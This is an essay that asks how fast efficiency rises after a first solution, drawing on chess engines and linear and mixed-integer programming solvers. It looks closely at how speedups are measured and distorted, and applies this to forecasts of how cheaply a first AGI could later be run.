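# How fast efficiency has risen after a problem was first solved, and what that suggests about AI after AGI

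## The question and the argument

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a program needs to do a given job. The first program to do a hard job usually wastes a great deal of computing, and programmers then spend years finding ways to do the same job with less.

Chess is an example of this pattern. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Twelve years later a program running on a mobile phone scored nine and a half points out of ten in a Buenos Aires tournament and beat a grandmaster, according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). The phone had a 528-megahertz processor, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*. Ten games is a small sample, and ChessBase and HIARCS both had a commercial stake in the program. The improvement came from both better chips and better chess programs.

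Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do. The first one may well be expensive to run. The question is whether later systems would match it with far less computing, as happened in chess, and if so, how soon and with how much less. The size of the reduction matters a lot. If the first AGI needed a whole data centre to do the work of one employee, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would let the same chips do the work of a thousand.

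### The terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, one algorithm starts at the top and may need a million checks. Another checks the middle name, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeats, which takes about twenty checks.

The algorithmic speedup is how many times less computing a later method needs to reach the same performance on the same hardware. It is about 50,000 in the worst case for the list of names. The hardware speedup is how many times faster, or cheaper, the same program runs on later machines. Reading the list from the top on a computer ten times as fast gives a hardware speedup of ten. The two speedups multiply, so using the better method on the faster computer makes the worst-case search about 500,000 times faster.

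An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold speedup is three orders of magnitude. The halving time is the time it takes for the computing needed for a fixed performance to fall by half. If that computing falls by a factor F over T years, the halving time is T divided by the base-2 logarithm of F. A thousandfold fall over ten years therefore means a halving time of about one year, since ten halvings are a 1,024-fold reduction.

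Systems that learn from data use computing power in two ways. Training compute is what a developer uses once to produce a model, such as weeks of work on a cluster of chips. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it runs, as when a chatbot answers a question. The amount needed for each can fall for different reasons. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the good reasoning a large model has produced. The small model needs less compute to run, but somebody had to train the large one first. For AGI, training compute mostly affects who can build a system, and inference compute mostly affects how many copies they can run.

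### Where the question came from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades people discussed this mostly in terms of hardware. In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk that focused on software instead. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), begins with the hardware argument they were answering. In that argument, Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) makes processors with the power of a brain cheap by about 2040, human-level AI follows within thirty years, and an intelligence explosion comes after that.

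Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early explosion would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. If the software arrives late, many fast processors will already exist, so the first program that works can run at great speed or in a great many copies. People now call this a hardware overhang, meaning that existing computers could do far more with better algorithms.

The same year, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists with no particular interest in AGI, made the much-quoted claim that in many areas the gains from better algorithms "have vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. The evidence was thin. Sherry and Thompson (2021) pointed out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the council had relied on progress in linear solvers, programs for one family of optimization problems, and that other algorithms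 may not behave the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, turned Good's idea into a question about rates of return. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much a system gains by using its cognitive work to improve its own cognition. He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons released by the fissions each neutron causes. A reaction grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one.

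Yudkowsky calls the pessimistic case the "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that an amount of work w improves performance only by log(w), because the search for improvements is exponentially hard. Reinvesting the gain then yields log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. If w is a million and the logarithms are natural, the first return is about 13.8, and reinvesting it adds roughly 0.00001. Yudkowsky did not believe in the fizzle, but he considered the question empirical and listed historical curves that seemed relevant, from chess ratings to the evolution of the human brain. Because the curves point to different conclusions, he warned against picking whichever one looks most like AI and extrapolating it. He thought it better to model the causes, for instance how chess programs improve as a function of computing power and the hours engineers put in.

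In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI, collected curves of past progress to learn how algorithms might improve after the advent of AGI. She reasoned that once intelligence is software, it can improve as fast as software does, so the history of algorithms is relevant. She wanted to know how fast progress is, whether it is smooth or comes in jumps, whether it speeds up or slows down, and how much comes from big insights rather than later tinkering. She wrote that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in somewhere between six months and five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long too. Across her six areas, the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. Some solvers for mixed-integer programming, a kind of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed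 every year.

Grace was also the first to explain why her numbers should not be applied directly to AGI. She wrote that "raw improvement rates are not necessarily strong indicators" of what happens after human-level AI. Her reasons all suggest that progress would be faster. Superhuman systems would probably be more productive researchers than people, mature AI would be valuable enough to attract much more investment, and there would be more people and better technology. She proposed measuring how much improvement a given amount of effort produces, then asking what happens when the effort grows. She could do little of this because outsiders can time a program but can rarely find out how many hours of work went into it, so most of her data cover only outputs.

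She also cautioned, in the opposite direction, that the algorithms people write about tend to be the ones that improved a lot, and that whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer qualities people care about. She therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys and advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic. In the discussion of MIRI's announcement, also titled *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one commenter guessed that she had picked the domains largely because their data were easiest to get.

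In July 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would clarify one of these records. In his post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he explains that chess programs improve through better software and bigger computers, but also because programmers tune new software to the bigger computers. To separate these effects, he proposed two matches. In one, an old engine plays on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds how little computing a new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine plays on new hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing the old engine needs to match it.

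The answers could differ enormously. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine won with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware. The speedup over the same period would then be 100-fold or 10,000-fold, depending on the level of play. The first match is the closer analogue for AGI, since it measures how little hardware a newer system needs to reach the older system's performance.

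One reader objected that choosing chess for its long history and tidy ratings favours a problem with slow, steady progress. Another said that modern engines owe their strength to neural networks that only modern hardware can train. Christiano replied that he cared about returns to research in general. If doubling the research doubles performance in several unrelated fields, that is some evidence that neural networks will behave similarly, and if such returns are rare, he would be more sceptical of any extrapolation.

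In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked more narrowly whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone, with the amount of computing hardware held fixed. They thought this was possible on a timescale of months.

### The argument

The reasoning that leads from old chess programs to AGI has four premises:

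1. The first solution to a hard problem is far from the most efficient one possible.
2. On past problems, researchers cut the computing needed by large factors within years of the first solution.
3. The first AGI will be a first solution of this kind.
4. Researchers will put at least as much effort into making AGI efficient as they put into past problems.

The conclusion is that the computing needed to match the first AGI will soon fall by large factors. This is an induction from past cases, so someone could accept all four premises and still think AGI will be an exception. Past rates of improvement are the basis for estimating how far and how fast it will fall. If the computing needed halves every year, it falls about a thousandfold in a decade, but if it halves every ten years, it falls only by half in that time.

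Computer scientists are familiar with the idea that first solutions are wasteful. Sherry and Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers, and found that the first in a family was often brute force, which they describe as straightforward but computationally inefficient. One of their examples is the optimal binary search tree, a way of arranging records so that look-ups are quick on average. The number of steps in the naive method grows exponentially with the number of records. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose steps grow only as a fixed power of that number, and in the same year Hu and Tucker published a method for a version of the problem whose steps grow only slightly faster than the number of records.

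A first solution that is already close to a limit would count against the argument. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a program 25% as efficient as the best possible program can double its efficiency only twice. Sherry and Thompson likewise suggest that some algorithms stopped improving because they were already optimal. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains will remain when AI can automate AI research. About four of those would make training as efficient as human learning, assuming the system took 10^28 operations to train. The rest would go beyond human efficiency, and Forethought says that part of the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

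A fair sample of problems in which large efficiency gains within years were uncommon would count against the record of such gains. Sherry and Thompson have something like this sample. Around half of their algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved at more than 1,000% a year. However, they counted only exact algorithms with guaranteed answers, and AI systems are not algorithms of that kind.

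Evidence that most of the improvement came from hardware would also count against the premise. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) credits computing power with 49% to 94% of the improvement in fields that include chess, Go and protein folding. Those shares measure gains in performance, not reductions in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so subtracting them from 100% does not give an algorithmic speedup. The measurements for AI may also be wrong. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data.

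Whether the first AGI will resemble a first solution, with much room left for efficiency gains, depends on how it is developed. Yudkowsky raised the possibility that a system reaches human level at the end of a run of self-improvement that has "already used up all low-hanging fruits". The same could happen without self-improvement if developers had spent years making a long line of earlier models more efficient and the AGI was the next in that line. Evidence that new models already have little room for efficiency gains when they are released would weaken the premise. Even then, gains from distillation may remain, because developers cannot distill the first AGI into a smaller model until it exists.

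Another difficulty is that AGI is a vaguer target than chess. "Play chess as well as Kasparov" is a fixed target, but "do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do" covers thousands of jobs, some of which might get cheap quickly while others stay expensive. Grace's remark about measurable and nebulous qualities applies here.

Grace's reasons for expecting faster progress after AGI also support the premise about effort. The premise would fail if researchers lost interest in the old target. Christiano noted that his first match understates progress to the extent that people stopped working on the old task. The same could happen with AGI if laboratories moved their researchers to building stronger systems and stopped improving the first one. Some of that work would probably improve efficiency at the old level anyway, but nobody would be aiming for that.

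Research effort might also be plentiful and still produce little improvement. Sherry and Thompson found that the rate of improvement fell in the decades after the 1970s, and one explanation they offered is that researchers had already found the easiest improvements. Eth and Davidson looked at two obstacles specific to AI. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of model could take months. They expected both to slow progress, but thought there were plausible ways around them, since better algorithms have in the past also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

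## How a speedup is measured

To measure an algorithmic speedup, an experimenter fixes a level of performance, runs an old program and a new one on the same machine until each reaches it, and divides the old time by the new time. One test problem is too few to be reliable, so the experimenter repeats this on many problems and averages the results. The answer depends on choices made at every step. On one set of problems, different choices gave speedups from 37 to 8,125 times for the same programs.

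*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the commercial solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020 on planning problems from mixed-integer programming. The performance level is easy to define here, because a solver must find the best plan and prove that no other plan is better. In chess, the level might be a rating or a win against a particular opponent.

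Measuring the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance also settles which unit to use. This matters because the same progress can look exponential in one unit and linear in another. Grace pointed out that as a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating rises linearly.

Comparing old and new solvers on one machine is still not perfectly fair. Solvers from 2020 will not run on a PC from 2001, so Koch and colleagues ran both generations on a modern eight-core desktop. The old mixed-integer solvers could use only one of its cores and none of its newer instructions, whereas the new ones could use all eight cores. Some of the measured "algorithmic" speedup therefore comes from the new solvers' ability to use newer hardware. The timings are also imprecise, because modern processors change their clock speed with the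 load. Koch and colleagues warn that run times commonly vary by 25% or more.

### Yearly factors and halving times

If a program gets g times faster every year, after T years it is g^T times faster. So a speedup S over T years corresponds to

- a yearly factor of S^(1/T), and
- a halving time of T × ln 2 / ln S.

A 3,300-fold speedup over 16 years is a yearly factor of 3,300^(1/16), or about 1.66. The halving time is 16 × ln 2 / ln 3,300, or about 1.4 years.

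These formulas spread the gain evenly over the period, even if most of it came from one release. A large error in S has a much smaller effect on the halving time. If the true speedup were 33,000 instead of 3,300, the halving time would drop only from 1.4 years to 1.1. An error in the dates matters about as much, since a speedup of 3,300 in 12 years gives a halving time of 1.0 years.

### Averaging over problems

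Speedups vary widely from problem to problem. Koch and colleagues list nine problems that they timed with an old solver on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and with a new solver on the modern desktop. The combined gain from hardware and software ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold.

The ordinary average of the run times depends almost entirely on the slowest problems. The geometric mean (multiply the N times together and take the Nth root) has the opposite weakness, because it treats a cut from a tenth of a second to a hundredth as equal to a cut from 1,000 seconds to 100. The usual compromise in this field is the shifted geometric mean, which adds a fixed number of seconds s to every time before averaging and subtracts it afterwards:

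(∏(tᵢ + s))^(1/N) − s

Suppose an old program takes 0.1, 10 and 1,000 seconds on three problems, and a new one takes 0.01, 10 and 1,000. The plain geometric mean falls from 10 seconds to 4.6, so the new program appears more than twice as fast, though it saves only 0.09 seconds in total. If we add 10 seconds to each time before taking the mean and subtract 10 afterward, the mean falls by less than half a percent. Mittelmann (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, gives 10 seconds as the typical shift.

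Grace averaged differently in her study of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. She divided each problem's time in the later competition by its time in the earlier one, then averaged the ratios. As she noted, this gives too much weight to problems that some program happened to solve unusually quickly the first time, so it understates progress.

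A solver's run time on a single problem often depends on luck. Berthold (2019), who works at FICO, the maker of the Xpress solver, ran Xpress on 240 problems, putting the rows and columns of each in ten random orders. Reordering doesn't change a problem mathematically, but the run time varied more than twofold on 118 of the problems and more than tenfold on 30. In the most extreme case, one ordering took 0.02 seconds and another ran out of time. Over the whole set, the best and worst orderings differed by only 4%. A speedup on a single problem may therefore be mostly noise, while an average over a couple of hundred is fairly reliable.

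The measured speedup also depends on which program represents each year. Koch and colleagues used a "virtual best" solver, an imaginary program that always picks the fastest real solver for the problem at hand. They did so because the three main commercial solvers around 2010 were about equally fast on average, yet on individual problems the fastest could beat the slowest by a factor of 1,000. A user could come close to the virtual best solver by running all the real ones side by side. This method probably favors the recent programs a little, because the new virtual solver takes the best of three mixed-integer solvers, each tried with one thread and with eight, while the old one takes the best of two.

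Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues (2019) show in *MIPLIB 2017* how much this choice matters. They compared the April 2011 and December 2018 versions of the same three commercial solvers, using the same hardware and 87 problems. The average time for a "virtual best" solver, which always picks the fastest of the three, fell from 36.3 seconds to 13.5, a speedup of 2.70 times. A "virtual worst" solver, which always picks the slowest, sped up 3.62 times. By the formula above, these speedups are about 14% and 18% a year. Gleixner and colleagues put the rate at roughly 16%.

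### When the old program never finishes

The largest distortions come from problems that the old program cannot solve. MIPLIB 2017, the test set of Gleixner and colleagues, has 240 benchmark problems. On 149 of them, none of the old solvers finished within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those problems.

If an old solver is stopped after 24 hours on a problem that a new one solves in 104 seconds, the speedup is at least 830, but its exact size is unknown. Koch and colleagues call it misleading to report 830 as the speedup itself, because the old solver might have needed 25 hours or a thousand years, and a program that runs out of memory will never finish. They also mention a huge linear-programming problem that no program could solve when it appeared in January 2008. In April 2009 a solver finished it after 139 days of computing, which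 they describe as "infinite progress in the first year".

A common workaround is to charge each unsolved problem the full time limit, or ten or a hundred times the limit as a penalty. The versions with penalties go by the names PAR10 and PAR100. Koch and colleagues tried these on the MIPLIB 2017 problems, with the same virtual solvers every time:

| Time charged for an unsolved problem | "Speedup" with a one-hour limit | "Speedup" with a 24-hour limit |
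|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The programs are the same in every cell. If a program fails on half the problems, counting each failure as ten times as long multiplies its geometric mean by the square root of ten, about 3.2, and the old solvers failed on well over half. A longer time limit has a similar effect. Over 20 years, a speedup of 37 means the running time halved every 3.8 years, and a speedup of 8,125 means it halved every 1.5 years.

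Koch and colleagues concluded that "we can arbitrarily inflate the numbers" by raising limits and penalties. They preferred to report the speedup on problems that both the old and new solvers could solve, which was about 50, separately from the share of problems that only the new solvers could solve. The speedup was measured on 105 of 339 problems, drawn from three editions of MIPLIB.

Even that number depends on which problems the experimenter leaves out. Koch and colleagues dropped problems that were too quick to time properly, and they note that a higher threshold for "too easy" gives a higher speedup. Grace excluded problems that ran out of time from her average rates, so her rate of progress did not rise when a problem went from unsolvable in the time allowed to easy.

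For AGI, the problems that both generations solved are the better comparison. The first AGI will by definition be able to do its job, so there will be an old solution to measure the speedup against. The newly solvable problems are more like jobs that only a later, stronger system could do.

### Old standard or new standard

A speedup also depends on how hard the task is. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of 1,000 takes up to 1,000 checks if you read from the top and about ten if you repeatedly halve the list, a speedup of about 100. With a million names, the same two methods give a speedup of about 50,000.

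If an old chess engine needs C_old(L) computing to play at level L, and a new engine needs C_new(L), the speedup at that level is C_old(L) / C_new(L). *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* uses two matches to measure the speedup at two levels. One match measures it at the old standard, the level the old engine reached on the hardware of its day, and the other at the new standard, the level the new engine reaches on modern hardware.

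Christiano expected the speedup to be larger at the new standard because programmers write for the computers they have. A modern chess engine may keep a very large table of positions in memory, spread its work over many cores, or evaluate positions with a neural network. These features help much more on a big machine than on a small one, where some will not fit. One commenter noted that the neural-network version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, needs more memory than a 1997 machine had. The speedup measured at the new standard includes gains from this adaptation as well as from improvements that would have helped on any computer. Christiano thought the usual measures of software progress fall somewhere between the two results.

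He set rules to keep the old-standard match fair. The experimenter may pick whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny computer, even if it is not the current champion, but must limit its memory to what the old machine had. He also wanted a check against a third engine, in case a quirk of one pairing distorted the result.

The new-standard match can fail for the same reason as the unsolved planning problems. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the old engine Rebel 6.0 lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the match showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much.

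In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers to compare how much hardware and algorithms had each contributed. This test does not directly measure how much computing is needed to reach a fixed standard, which we would need to know to forecast AGI's running cost.

For AGI, the new-standard number would be how much more computing the first system needs than its successors to match their performance. Anyone who used it to forecast the cost of running a system with the first AGI's abilities could expect far too many cheap copies.

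### Work done in advance

The halving method for finding a name works only if the list is in alphabetical order. Sorting a million names takes roughly 20 million comparisons, as much work as reading the whole list 20 times, so for a single search it is quicker to read the unsorted list from the top. Over a thousand searches, sorting adds about 20,000 comparisons per search, so the speedup over reading from the top is about 50. The speedup approaches 50,000 only after a great many searches.

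If preparation takes time P, each run takes time R and people run the program n times, the average time per run is P/n + R. A timing test usually measures only R.

Chess programs have long looked up some answers that were prepared in advance, partly on large computers. An opening book stores good early moves, and an endgame table stores the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. These seem to add modestly to playing strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that the seven-piece endgame tables, which take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 Elo rating points, and that opening books add less.

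One commenter objected that only modern hardware can train neural networks, and gave the example of KataGo, a free Go program. Running on one processor core and looking almost no moves ahead, it held a strong amateur rank on an online server, a rank that older programs could not reach on large computing clusters. Christiano wanted the experiment to exclude anything prepared with more computing than the old engine's makers could have afforded, or at least to measure its effect. Otherwise, he argued, the result would overstate what human research achieves.

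For an AI system, P is the training compute and R is the inference compute. Suppose a later system matched the first AGI with a tenth of the inference compute but ten times the training compute. Measuring inference alone would show a tenfold gain and leave out the tenfold rise in training compute.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can tune their programs to the problems in a public benchmark. Koch and colleagues say there has been considerable tuning on the MIPLIB problems, which helps the newer solvers and may make progress look larger than it was. They also ran every solver on its default settings. Hand-tuning could arguably help the old solvers more, since their defaults were cruder, although the new ones have more settings to tune.

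A solver's settings can greatly affect how many problems it solves. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a tool that automatically chooses settings for IBM's CPLEX solver. With this tool, CPLEX 12.9 solved 232 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 problems. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019) reports that the previous version solved 195 within two hours. The versions differ and the test conditions may too, but much of the gap probably comes from the settings.

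Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has published comparisons of optimization software since the late 1990s and has looked for signs that solvers were tuned to the test problems. One of his linear-programming benchmarks has 49 public problems and 16 hidden ones. A solver listed as XOPT took 4.15 times as long as the fastest solver on the public problems and 6.63 times as long on the full set. Tuning to the public problems could explain the difference, but the hidden problems may also suit XOPT less well.

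He also shuffles the rows and columns of the MIPLIB problems. In October 2025 a solver called OptVerse averaged 117 seconds and its rival COPT averaged 133. After a fresh shuffle, COPT averaged 101 seconds and OptVerse 173. The solver versions had also changed, so this is at most weak evidence that the shuffle caused the reversal.

Tuning does not always have a large effect. The organizers of the SAT competitions reuse some problems from year to year and generate others for each competition. Grace found more progress on the newly generated problems, which nobody could have tuned for individually.

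Selective reporting can distort a measured speedup as much as tuning can. In November 2018, at the annual meeting of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, the solver company Gurobi advertised that its program was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. It had taken the times from Mittelmann's log files, using 99 problems it had chosen. In Mittelmann's own results for all 240 problems, Gurobi was 1.48 times faster than CPLEX and 2.01 times faster than Xpress.

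In *MIP Benchmarking*, FICO objected that a developer should not pick a subset of a benchmark and present it as the whole, and that people had quoted a PAR10 score as though it were a speedup. Gurobi retracted the claims and apologised, saying that it had thought its selection was fair and now saw that it was not. IBM and FICO nevertheless told Mittelmann to remove their solvers from his benchmarks, and he removed Gurobi's results too. FICO said publicly that it withdrew because such benchmarks were of limited value to its customers.

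Mittelmann's *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* records that some Gurobi results returned in late November 2019. His *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* reports that Gurobi left again in August 2024 and that MindOpt followed that December. This time Gurobi said that many of the test sets no longer met current standards for size, and that checking for over-tuning, especially by machine learning, took more time and resources than the benchmark's administrators had. The longest-running public comparison of these solvers therefore lacks some results from the leading commercial programs, and for recent years outsiders depend more on the companies' own tests.

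## Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming has one of the longest records of efficiency gains in computing, beginning in 1947 with clerks using desk calculators. Researchers have since rerun some of the old programs on newer machines, so for part of the record we can separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains.

A linear program is the problem of choosing quantities so that a total, such as profit, comes out as large or as small as possible while certain limits hold. The total and the limits may only add up the quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. Suppose a workshop earns $50 on a table, which takes 6 hours of carpentry and 1 hour of painting, and $40 on a bookcase, which takes 4 hours of carpentry and 2 of painting. It has 24 hours for carpentry and 6 for painting. With x tables and y bookcases, the linear program is:

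- maximize 50x + 40y
- subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with x and y at least zero.

The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 bookcases, which earns $210.

In a mixed-integer program, some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers. If nobody will buy half a bookcase, the best plan is 4 tables and no bookcases, for $200. Rounding 1.5 bookcases down to 1 would earn only $190, so solving the linear program and rounding the answer isn't enough.

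### Where solvers save time

On a graph, the workshop's possible plans fill a four-sided region, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex algorithm, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighboring corner is better. Here it can go from making nothing to making 4 tables ($200), and then to 3 tables and 1.5 bookcases ($210).

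Real problems can have millions of variables, and every move involves solving a system of equations. Programmers save time by choosing edges that lead to the best corner in fewer moves and by skipping arithmetic with zeros, which are common because each limit usually involves only a few variables. A variant called the dual simplex algorithm starts from a plan that looks too good because it breaks some limits, and repairs it step by step. This helps when someone adds a limit to a problem the solver has already solved, since the old answer often needs only a small repair.

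Barrier methods, also called interior-point methods, move through the middle of the feasible region instead of along its edges. They take far fewer steps than simplex, but each step requires much more calculation. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, found no rule that reliably predicts which method will work best on a given problem. Most commercial solvers therefore include several methods, and some run them at the same time.

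Before any of this, the solver simplifies the problem, a stage called presolve. Robert Bixby, a mathematician who co-founded the solver companies CPLEX and Gurobi, shows why this matters in slides from a talk, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). He reduces a customer's problem to maximizing x + y when 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and both are whole numbers, possibly negative. Dividing by two gives x + y ≤ 0.5, and x + y must be a whole number, so the maximum is 0. A search that tries different ranges for x and y never finishes, because whenever it raises x, y can fall by the same amount and keep the total at 0.5. The customer's model had only 51 variables, but the solver examined 32 million cases over 1.4 days and got no closer to an answer.

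The search itself is called branch-and-bound. For the workshop, the solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets 1.5 bookcases. It then splits the problem in two:

- With at least two bookcases, the best plan earns $180.
- With at most one bookcase, the best plan is 3⅓ tables and one bookcase, for about $207. This still has a fraction, so the solver splits again. At most three tables gives $190 and at least four gives $200.

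The $200 plan uses whole numbers and no remaining branch of the tree can beat it, so the solver stops after five linear programs. The tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

A cutting plane is an extra limit that removes fractional plans without removing any whole-number ones. Halving the carpentry limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12. Adding the painting limit gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, so x + y ≤ 4.5. Tables and bookcases come in whole numbers, so x + y ≤ 4. With this limit, the solution to the linear program is 4 tables for $200, and the solver needs two linear programs instead of five. Combining cuts with branching gives branch-and-cut, which most modern solvers use. They also use heuristics, quick searches for a good plan, because finding one early lets them discard more of the tree.

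A smaller search tree can greatly reduce solving time. On one supply-chain model that Bixby describes, CPLEX's 1997 version examined 489,870 branches and took 3,466 seconds, while the 2007 version examined 12 and took 0.63 seconds.

### A field that seemed finished

The first sizeable linear program was to find the cheapest diet that met a person's nutritional needs. The economist George Stigler had guessed that it would cost $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. In 1947 Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards tried Dantzig's new simplex method on the problem. Nine clerks with desk calculators needed 120 man-days to find the true minimum of $39.69, according to *History of the Diet Problem*.

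Sources disagree about the number of constraints in Stigler's diet problem. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives 21 constraints and 77 variables. Bixby's later slides, including *Linear Programming* (2022), give nine constraints, as does *History of the Diet Problem*. Nine is almost certainly right, because Stigler set minimums for nine nutritional quantities.

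In 1953 Dantzig and the programmer William Orchard-Hays solved another version of the diet model, with 26 constraints and 71 variables, in about eight hours on a card-programmed calculator. An operator spent much of that time feeding in cards by hand. Their first attempt, which recalculated a large table of numbers (the inverse of a matrix) at every step, had gone so badly that Dantzig was appalled. He then remembered Alex Orden's suggestion to store the inverse as a product of simple factors, and solvers used this method for more than twenty years. This is an early algorithmic speedup, but nobody can now measure it.

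By the early 1970s solvers could handle 32,000 constraints. The methods then changed little, and by the mid-1980s the general view was that linear programming software had matured. People expected computers to get faster but thought the simplex algorithm, then nearly forty years old, had little room for improvement. In 1987 and 1988 Bixby sought funding for research on linear programming computation and got none.

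One sign that people were wrong was an airline model for assigning planes to routes, which had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables and was known as "unsolvable". Bixby ran the first version of CPLEX on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer, and the program got stuck before it found any plan that met all the constraints.

The revival came from theory. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid algorithm solves any linear program in time that grows only as a fixed power of the program's size, but the algorithm was too slow and numerically unstable to use. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method had a better guaranteed running time and also worked in practice. AT&T built a commercial system around it, which largely failed. But other researchers noticed the method's connection to older barrier methods, and by about 1991 they had barrier software that could compete with simplex.

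Competition also improved simplex. When a barrier program solved the "unsolvable" airline model in 1,200 seconds, John Gregory of Cray Research recommended giving up on simplex. Bixby instead tried the dual simplex algorithm with a rule called steepest edge, which picks the direction that improves the plan most per unit of distance. On one workstation, the same version of CPLEX took these times on the airline model:

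| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig's original rule | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest edge | 273 |

So dual simplex, which Carlton Lemke had published in 1954, beat the primal method a hundredfold once somebody worked on it properly.

Bixby measured how much faster CPLEX became at solving linear programs between 1988 and 2004. Algorithms improved by a factor of 3,300 and machines by a factor of 1,600, for a combined speedup of 5.28 million. (His article prints the product as "3300 · 2000", which must be a slip because its total is 5,280,000.) He called the gain from algorithms "far in excess" of the gain from machines, but the two halved solution times at similar rates, about every 1.4 years for algorithms and every 1.5 years for machines.

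For 2004 he counted the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier on each problem, a choice he acknowledged is debatable. It matters little here, because a user who ran all three and stopped when one finished would use at most three times as much computing, which still leaves a speedup of at least 1,100.

### Eighty-two years in a minute

*Designing a Digital Future*, the 2010 report of the US president's science advisers, repeats the field's most famous example, a production planning model described by Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin. Solving the model would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

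The 82-year figure is an extrapolation from timings that Bixby appears to have made. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4, with a planning model of 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. It finished after 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a speedup of 43,500 over the 1988 version. The 43,000 figure is therefore a measurement on fixed hardware. The 82 years comes from multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for slower processors.

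It is also a measurement on a single model, and the speedup is 13 times Bixby's average of 3,300 for roughly the same years. I wouldn't expect a typical problem to speed up as much. But according to a note on the slide, the algorithm was Dantzig's primal simplex, so in this case the gain came from better ways of carrying out decades-old mathematics.

Progress on linear programs slowed sharply after 2004. Bixby found no significant algorithmic improvement until about 2015, then roughly a threefold gain on large models by 2022. Practitioners again consider linear programming a solved problem, though solvers still fail on about 2% of real mixed-integer problems because the linear programs inside them are too hard.

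### Mixed-integer programs and the trillion

Mixed-integer programming also stagnated, but for a different reason. The codes of the 1970s worked well enough for some companies to rely on them, and vendors didn't change the basic method until the late 1990s. Meanwhile, academics kept publishing new ideas for thirty years. Ralph Gomory had published cutting planes in 1958, and in 1983 and 1987 researchers modified commercial solvers to show that cuts and presolve could solve real problems that had seemed intractable, but vendors still didn't adopt these techniques.

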